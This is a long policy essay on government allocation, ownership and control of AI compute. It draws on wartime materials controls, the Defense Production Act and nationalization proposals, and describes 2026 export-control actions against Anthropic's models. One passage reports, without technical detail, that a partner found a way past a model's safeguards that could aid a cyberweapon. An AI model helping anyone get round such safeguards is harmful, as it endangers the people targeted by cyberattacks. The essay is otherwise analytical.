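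The timing makes it very unlikely that the plan caused the surge. It is weaker evidence about whether the plan reduced waste and hoarding, and there is little good data on either. The allotment figures show that officials could keep total rights to a metal close to its supply without owning the metal, but they did so after the worst shortages had passed.

### Korea and the steel seizure

The Army's atomic bomb project had also depended on these controls. *General Priorities Program*, a volume of the Manhattan Project's official history, lists the Controlled Materials Plan among them. The government revived the plan for the same three metals in July 1951, during the Korean War, and kept it until mid-1953. The Atomic Energy Commission was one of the claimants. The legal basis for the revived plan was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which let the President allocate scarce materials and decide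 the order in which companies filled contracts.

In April 1952 steelworkers were about to strike. The steel companies refused to raise wages without a larger price increase than the government would allow. President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies kept title to the mills, and their managers stayed in charge, acting for the government.

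The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President needed authority from Congress or the Constitution, and had neither. Congress had passed laws that allowed seizures in some situations, but Truman had not followed their procedures. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the President seize plants in labor disputes, and had decided against it. After the ruling, the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

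The Court did not rule out all government seizures of factories. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that the President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the action conflicts with Congress's decisions. A president who seized private data centers without a law authorizing it would face the same objection Truman did. An order to allocate chips would have a stronger legal basis if it stayed within the Defense Production Act.

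### What survives in the Defense Production Act

Congress let several parts of the Defense Production Act expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to control wages and prices, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A separate 1948 law still lets the President take over a plant, for fair payment, if its owner refuses certain military orders.

The Defense Department still puts a priority rating of DO or DX on roughly 300,000 orders a year. A company must fill DX orders before DO orders, and DO orders before unrated ones. The department reserves DX for a short list of programs that its most senior officials have approved, which helps prevent a repeat of the ratings inflation of 1941.

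The government uses its allocation power much less often. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to hold back exports of masks, gloves and respirators so that American buyers could have them. The President can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that meeting defense needs any other way would seriously disrupt the market.

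A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit such control to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. If it passed, a permanent system for allotting chips would need a separate law.

The Act's main powers also expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress later extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The House bill would add another five years. The law firm Haynes Boone explains that agencies cannot put priority ratings on new contracts during a lapse. Officials who allotted chips every quarter would have trouble if their authority lapsed mid-quarter.

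Officials have already applied the Defense Production Act to AI. Executive Order 14110 used the Act's power to collect information from industry to require reports of large training runs. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to obtain technology from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that the law was ambiguous and that the government's authority depended on exactly what it demanded.

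Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday, February 27. That night President Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using the company's products (Business Today, 2026). The Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California later found that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

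The dispute was about the conditions on which Anthropic sold its models. A priority order normally moves the government ahead of other customers for something a company already sells, so an order for chips or data center time would be a more conventional use of the Act. Such an order would work better on an American cloud company than on a chipmaker. The government could make Nvidia fill its order first, but TSMC, which manufactures the chips in Taiwan, would not have to produce them any faster.

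In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense to favor particular industries under the Act. A plan to divide up the country's compute would be open to the same complaint, since most of the affected companies have nothing to do with the military.

### Dividing up compute

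For compute, the Defense Department could be the claimant for the military, and the Energy Department for the national laboratories. The National Science Foundation could request compute for universities, and the Commerce Department for companies.

Commerce would then account for nearly all the demand. In 1944 the military agencies received more than half of the carbon steel, so the largest decisions were about dividing metal between parts of the war effort. With compute, they would be about how much to give OpenAI, Google, Meta and their smaller competitors. Wartime officials could ask whether the Army needed more tanks before a planned landing. Officials allocating compute would have no comparable goal to help them decide whether a new model from OpenAI should come before one from Google, or before Meta's advertising system.

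The government would also have to choose what unit to allot. It could allot new chips, which would resemble allotting steel. Few companies design the chips and few factories make them, so officials would have few orders to check. But unlike steel, which is used up when a company builds a tank with it, a chip can work for years. Allotting only new chips would therefore leave the large existing stock under its owners' control.

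Allotting hours of use would cover old and new chips alike. A developer could prepare something like a bill of materials for a training run. Take one the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a developer might achieve 40 percent of that speed:

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> / (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 1.25 × 10<sup>12</sup> seconds, or about 350 million chip-hours.

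That is as much computing as 160,000 H100s could do in a quarter. The American stock of chips at the end of 2026, roughly estimated at 36 million H100-equivalents, could supply about 79 billion chip-hours in the same time. A run of this size would need less than half a percent of those hours, so a modest cut in everyone's allotment would not stop it.

Users can't hoard chip-hours, because an hour that a chip spends idle is lost. Rationing hours would therefore avoid one of the problems with rationing metal, but unused allotments would be more wasteful. An hour on one of 100,000 linked chips is also worth more to a developer than an hour on a chip by itself, so the government would have to allot different kinds of hours separately, as the War Production Board did with 13 categories of carbon steel.

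Renting makes allotment by the hour easier in one respect, because a developer could take its allotment to any cloud company with free chips, much as the turret maker took its number to a steel mill. If the government allotted chips to the cloud companies instead, those companies would still decide which developers could use them.

A cloud company may have promised its chips to one developer for years, so officials would have to override the contract or wait for it to end before reallocating the chips. Some developers, such as Google, also own chips that they can use without placing an order with anyone. The War Production Board faced a similar problem with paper companies that made their own wood pulp, and it had to set how much of that pulp each one could use. Officials would have to meter Google's data centers in the same way.

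American companies can also rent chips abroad. If Oracle had no allotted hours left in Texas, a developer could try a data center in Norway. A plan that allotted hours only at American sites might therefore push work abroad, unless it also counted the hours American companies rented there.

The wartime experience with small users suggests exempting them. Millions of people use AI models without knowing what chips run them, so the government would have to allot chips to the companies that run the models and let those companies serve their own customers. A fair division of chips would not help a data center that was waiting for memory or electricity, just as steel alone was not enough for ships that lacked valves.

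### Public schemes and first call for American buyers

Existing public schemes do not affect most of the market. The National Science Foundation started the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. American researchers apply by describing their projects, and successful applicants receive time on public supercomputers or credits from companies. The Atomic Energy Commission lent its uranium to researchers in a similar way, but the National AI Research Resource depends partly on what companies choose to contribute.

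The amounts are small by industry standards. Microsoft offered the pilot $20 million in cloud credits. At $2.50 an hour, that would buy 8 million H100 hours, or about 2 percent of the training run above. This could help a university department a great deal, but it would not let universities train models that compete with those of the largest companies.

India has tried a larger version. By 2025 its government had signed up private data centers with more than 30,000 AI chips in total, and it paid up to 40 percent of the cost of compute for approved startups and researchers. The data centers joined voluntarily and kept their chips. A government can do a lot to help particular users this way, but it cannot stop anyone else from buying compute.

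The proposed GAIN AI Act would have required chip companies to offer their advanced chips to American customers before they could get a licence to sell them to China and certain other countries. Companies would also have had to certify that they had no backlog of American orders. The Senate included a version in its annual defense bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law.

This rule would have worked like a priority rating with only two ranks. It would not have ranked Nvidia's American customers against each other, so the largest cloud companies could still have bought most of the chips. While American demand exceeds supply, there is always a backlog, so a right to buy first could become a ban on exports. The January 2026 limit avoids this problem by capping shipments to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

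### Allocation compared with ownership

If the government allocated compute, it would not have to buy the chips or bear the loss in their value as they aged. It could correct a bad decision in the next quarter without transferring any property. Allotments would also limit developers' activities more directly than government ownership of the chips would.

But an allotment system would need constant decisions, and companies would lobby over every one. The War Production Board could rely on patriotism, price controls and the expectation that the war would end, none of which a peacetime agency would have. If officials regularly gave a data center's computing hours to customers who paid less, its owner would have less reason to build another and might sue for compensation.

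A government that bought every AI chip would still have to allocate the chips among requests from OpenAI, Google and the Pentagon, just as the Atomic Energy Commission had to divide up the uranium it owned.

The government needs neither ownership nor a national plan for narrower aims. It can buy compute for universities on the market, and the Defense Production Act lets it move an urgent military order ahead of others. Allotments become useful when officials want to change how the whole supply is divided, such as by limiting the share that goes to training new models. Officials would then need accurate records of who is using which chips. The War Production Board got comparable records from the mills' shipping reports, but no government yet has them for compute.

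## Proposals for state ownership of only the largest training clusters

Some writers want the state to own or host only the clusters large enough to train the most capable models, while hospitals, film studios and small AI companies keep their chips. This would be a much smaller task than rationing every hour of computing, which would require records from the whole industry. Congress made a similar exception in 1946 for laboratory equipment too slow to make enough material for a bomb in a reasonable time.

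### Defining a large cluster

An official could define such a cluster by its chips, its electricity supply or the operations it can perform. Take 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. In 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, the cluster performs

100,000 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 7.776 million ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

That is a little more than half of what xAI used to train Grok 4.

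An H100 draws about 700 watts, and its share of the server, network and cooling roughly doubles that, so the cluster needs about 140 megawatts. Electricity is the easiest of the three for outsiders to check, but a limit in megawatts would allow more computing power as chips improved. About 44,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s would match the cluster's speed and might need only 90 megawatts.

A smaller cluster can also do the same work if it runs for longer. A training run that takes 90 days on 100,000 H100s would take 900 days on 10,000. Few developers would wait that long, because a rival who started later with better chips and methods would finish first. Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that this pressure limits useful training runs to 14 or 15 months. About 21,000 H100s could finish the same run in 14 months. A government that wanted to own every cluster capable of this run would therefore have to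 set its limit closer to 21,000 chips than to 100,000.

Both figures are small by current standards. At the same efficiency, Colossus 2 could finish the run in about six days. The 100,000-chip cluster has a peak speed of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, the level at which President Biden's 2023 order required owners to report a cluster. Probably no cluster was that fast when Biden signed the order, but dozens may be now.

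### Who has proposed what

People often use "nationalization" to describe four different arrangements. If a state owns a cluster, it can decide who uses the machines. If it hosts one, as the Energy Department plans to do on federal land, it provides the site and sets conditions, but a company owns the machines. Under a monitoring scheme, officials only inspect. Under a public option, the state builds its own clusters and companies keep theirs.

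The AI strategist Charles Jennings argued in a 2023 essay for Politico that the United States needed "to nationalize key parts of AI" and proposed a "Humane AI Commission", according to *What AI nationalization could really look like*, a feature from June 2026. "Key parts" could include models and companies as well as clusters. OODA Loop, a technology and security publication, describes a version of nationalization based on the Atomic Energy Commission, in which the federal government would own the infrastructure and companies would operate it.

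In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, both predicted and proposed a US government project to build AI more capable than people. He expected the project to be running by 2027 or 2028, with the leading researchers moved to a secure site and an enormous cluster for their work. He did not think the government had to own the companies. He suggested that it might work with them as the Defense Department works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with cloud companies and AI developers.

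*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) proposes a public option, in which the government would build its own data centers, train its own models and hire its own experts. Private clusters would remain privately owned, but companies would face rules like those for public utilities. For example, a cloud provider might have to serve all customers on equal terms, or might be barred from developing models itself.

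Sitaraman and Pascal consider existing federal programs too small. The Energy Department had asked for $455 million for an AI initiative called FASST. At $35,000 per chip, including servers and networking, that would buy 13,000 H100s, about an eighth of the 100,000-chip cluster.

Plans for a single international facility go much further. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, the only institution in the world that would be allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else.

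This plan also has an atomic precedent. In March 1946 a State Department panel led by David Lilienthal, later the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants. Countries could run less dangerous facilities, such as small research reactors, under licence. The Soviet Union rejected a revised version, and Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act that summer.

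The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, published a draft international agreement in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about 1/300 of the operations used in the example. Owners of clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent efficiency would take about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the limit on unmonitored clusters leaves a large margin for error. The draft relies on monitoring and does not require governments to take title to the chips.

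The best-known American bill of 2026, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18, would give the public shares in companies rather than ownership of clusters. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, equal to half the equity of companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, according to Aruba Today's *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants*. A public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion would hold the shares and pay out 5 percent a year, or a little over $1,000 per American. Quartz (2026) reports that companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI operations. Sanders writes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the government would also get voting shares and equal representation on each company's board.

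President Trump has suggested a federal stake in AI companies too, but Fortune (2026) reports that the White House had not said how large it would be or how the government would use it. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of mass unemployment and a collapse in AI investment. Taking over the largest clusters would do little about either, because companies could still use AI to replace workers and investors could still lose money.

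| Proposal | Owner of the largest clusters | Private development of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Companies, possibly in a joint venture with the government | Largely absorbed into the project |
| Sitaraman and Pascal | Companies, with separate public clusters | Continues under regulation |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | An international body | Banned |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Any owner, under monitoring | Banned above 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
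| Sanders | Companies in which the public owns half the stock | Continues |

Only the consortium would clearly give a public body the sole right to run the largest clusters. Jennings may have wanted something similar within one country.

### Ways around the threshold

A company could avoid a limit on cluster size by splitting a training run among smaller sites. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site take many steps before exchanging results with the others.

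The startup Prime Intellect used such a method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on as many as 112 H100s spread over three continents. The sites compressed their updates and exchanged them once every 100 steps, which reduced the data they sent about 400-fold. Developers usually estimate training compute as six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. INTELLECT-1 was trained on a trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, roughly a five-thousandth of the run in the example. The method worked, but strangers pooling their chips were still far from the frontier.

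Large companies are better placed to split a training run across sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked a site in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin for training. The government could respond by counting all the chips used in a run, wherever they are. That rule would be easy to apply to a training licence but not to ownership. If an engineer connected ten private sites with 10,000 H100s each and the total crossed the limit, the government would have to buy all ten sites' chips or wait for the engineer to disconnect them.

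Better methods weaken the threshold even if nobody tries to evade it. Egan estimates that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, which would mean a tenfold fall in about 27 months. A private cluster of 10,000 H100s could then train a model in 90 days that would need 100,000 H100s today.

Past models roughly fit that rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, did better on most tests and took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, a sixth as many. At Egan's rate, the requirement would also have fallen to about a sixth in that time. This is only one comparison, and DeepSeek may have benefited from text that other companies' models had written.

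To slow this erosion, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would restrict research into more efficient training, which would mean policing what scientists study as well as which machines they use. A government that owned the largest clusters could instead lower the limit every year and keep buying smaller clusters. Alternatively, it could let the limit rise with the frontier and accept that private developers would reach today's capabilities a few years later.

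Developers can also improve a finished model with far less hardware than training it required. In early 2025 DeepSeek described giving its V3 base model practice problems and strengthening the approaches that led to correct answers. The model's score on a test from an American high school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about eight days, or 4 percent of the chip-hours it had used to train V3. A cluster that small would fall below almost any ownership limit. Some companies now use much more computing power at this stage. Adding it to the training total would bring their larger projects over a limit, but would not catch a developer that used little computing power to improve a model someone else had trained.

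A model can also perform better when it uses more computation to answer a question. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 raised its score on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI from 76 to 88 percent by using 172 times as much computation per puzzle. A user can spread this computation over many chips without the fast links that training needs. Even a government that owned every training cluster could not tell from a model's training run how well the model would perform on other people's hardware.

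Once a developer publishes a model's weights, owning the cluster that trained it no longer gives the state control over who uses the model. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models with public weights trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. State ownership would let officials withhold the weights of models trained on the state's own clusters, but it would not stop DeepSeek or another foreign developer from publishing theirs.

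A compute threshold is still useful despite these weaknesses, because training a new frontier model takes an enormous cluster, and officials can measure a cluster before anyone knows what the model can do. But the threshold works better for deciding which developers to review than for deciding which clusters the state should own. If it catches too many clusters, a review wastes some of the inspectors' time, while an ownership rule costs the government billions of dollars for each extra cluster. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials publish a compute or capability screen so developers know when to expect a review, and keep the detailed tests secret.

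### Power, security and competence

Supporters of public clusters argue that a few executives should not control such an important technology. Sitaraman and Pascal expect Congress, the courts and the press to watch a public AI program more closely than they watch private companies. They also worry that the government will become dependent on its suppliers, and point to the influence Elon Musk had over the war in Ukraine through his control of the Starlink satellite network.

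A public program could still be secret. The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion while most members of Congress knew nothing about it. A state monopoly on the largest clusters would also give the president and a few officials the power that supporters want to take from executives.

In a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that such disputes over who sets the limits make nationalization plausible. One danger of state ownership is that no company could refuse such uses if the government owned and ran the only clusters that could train such models. Supporters can answer that elected officials, not company managers, should make decisions about war. But that answer depends on Congress and the courts being able to stop an official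 who breaks the law, which is harder when the work is secret.

Aschenbrenner argued that private laboratories could not keep their models from Chinese spies and that a government project could protect them better. The government has experience with guarded sites and secret work. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thinks the comparison with the Manhattan Project soon fails, but that some of the project's surviving institutions, now in the Energy Department, could help with AI.

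Government control does not always keep out spies, however. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb before the United States had tested one. A single national facility would also be an obvious target for sabotage, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project for AI. Several private clusters are harder to disable at once, but a thief needs only one with poor security. The government could reduce that risk by setting security standards for private owners.

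Opponents also expect officials to protect favored companies from competition. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline fares and routes. Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to fix the board, decided that the airlines' influence over it was so entrenched that abolishing the board was the only effective way to help passengers. This example is stronger evidence against regulation than against public ownership, because the airlines were private.

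The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress split it up in 1974 partly because of that conflict of interest. An agency that both ran the largest AI clusters and judged whether their models were safe would have the same conflict. The security expert Bruce Schneier has raised a similar objection to Sanders's bill, saying that the companies would keep control and the government would acquire "a conflict of interest when it comes time to regulate them" (quoted in Boulard, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill Designed to Create Greater Public Ownership*). Schneier may overstate how much control the companies would keep, since Sanders wants the government to have half the votes, but any large public shareholding would create the conflict of interest he describes.

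Sitaraman and Pascal argue that private AI markets are already so concentrated that a few companies could suppress innovation. This argument favors public clusters, which would give customers one more choice, but counts against taking over private ones. A public monopoly would leave only one organization at the frontier, and nobody else could check its results by training a similar model.

People also disagree about whether the government could run a frontier cluster well. Sitaraman and Pascal want it to hire its own staff because contractors have often charged high prices for poor work, as with the failed launch of the federal health insurance website in 2013. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who has worked for an Energy Department laboratory and Microsoft, replies in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) that they overlook a better kind of contracting. The Energy Department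 has worked for decades with the organizations that run its laboratories and with IBM and HPE, which build its supercomputers.

The department's record partly supports Lockwood. The El Capitan supercomputer is the same kind of machine as the cluster in the example, though less than half its size. The laboratories can run such a machine, but they have not shown that they can train a leading model on it. They would probably have to hire a company like Anthropic or OpenAI to do that, much as the Commission hired General Electric.

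In notes on *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Lockwood asks what would stop developers from moving to countries with fewer rules, since money, power and cooling are available elsewhere. Export controls on chips would make a move harder, but they allow large sales to many friendly countries. If the American government took over every large cluster at home, companies would have a strong reason to build the next ones in those countries.

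### Control without ownership in 2026

The US government gained a great deal of influence over the most capable models in 2026 without taking title to any cluster. This began informally in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the White House intervened in how the company could deploy it. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that officials had no specific legal authority to intervene, and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored them.

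On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He directed officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities, not a compute threshold. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory licence for new models.

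Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees and those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The order was the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

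The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as narrow. The company said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the risk, and the government did not publish its evidence.

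The controls lasted less than three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rescinded them on June 30, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company had restored access to Fable worldwide by July 1.

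The order's legal basis was uncertain. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it. But people who send Fable a question receive only an answer, not the weights or the code, and the Commerce Department had previously said that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible government reply that a foreign company could ask the model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. It finds the reply weak because the rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein thought the order was at least plausible, but noted that in January the House had passed a bill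 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests lawmakers thought the existing law did not cover it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23. War on the Rocks quotes the company's claim that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest."

The order also affected companies it was not addressed to. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad release in early July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that developers now need the government's permission in practice, because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. The center is close to the Democratic Party and critical of the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What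 Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the right, also calls the arrangement an involuntary licensing system.

Neither developers nor the public can be sure what rules this system follows. The White House finalized the framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In a Center for American Progress article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner listed the models it covers among the unknowns in October. He warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, but with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule the president.

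### What ownership would add to control

These events support the argument that controlling frontier AI does not require owning it. One letter made two of the world's most capable models unavailable, even though cloud companies kept their chips and Anthropic kept its weights. *What AI nationalization could really look like* calls growing government influence over private companies "soft nationalization", and reports the view that it would be easier and cheaper than taking a company over. A complete data center with the computing power of 100,000 H100s costs about $5 billion, not including the staff to use it.

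Conversely, a government could own a cluster but have little say over what a tenant trained on it, or own half of a company's stock but always vote with its managers.

Still, the June order gave the government only the power to stop something. It came after Anthropic had trained both models, so a thief could still have stolen the weights, and the order would have been useless if the company had already published them. Officials also could not use it to choose what Anthropic built next. The owner of a cluster, by contrast, can refuse a training run before it starts, see how the machines are being used, and assign them to other work.

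A licence for large training runs would give the government the first of those powers, and inspections could provide much of the second. Assigning machines to other work is harder if the government doesn't own them. Officials might want to spend months testing a model that no company plans to sell, or train one for a public purpose that would never make money. It is easier to forbid a company to release a model than to make it do good research. But the government would need only one or two clusters for this work, which it could build or rent, as Sitaraman and Pascal suggest, without taking the largest ones from their owners.
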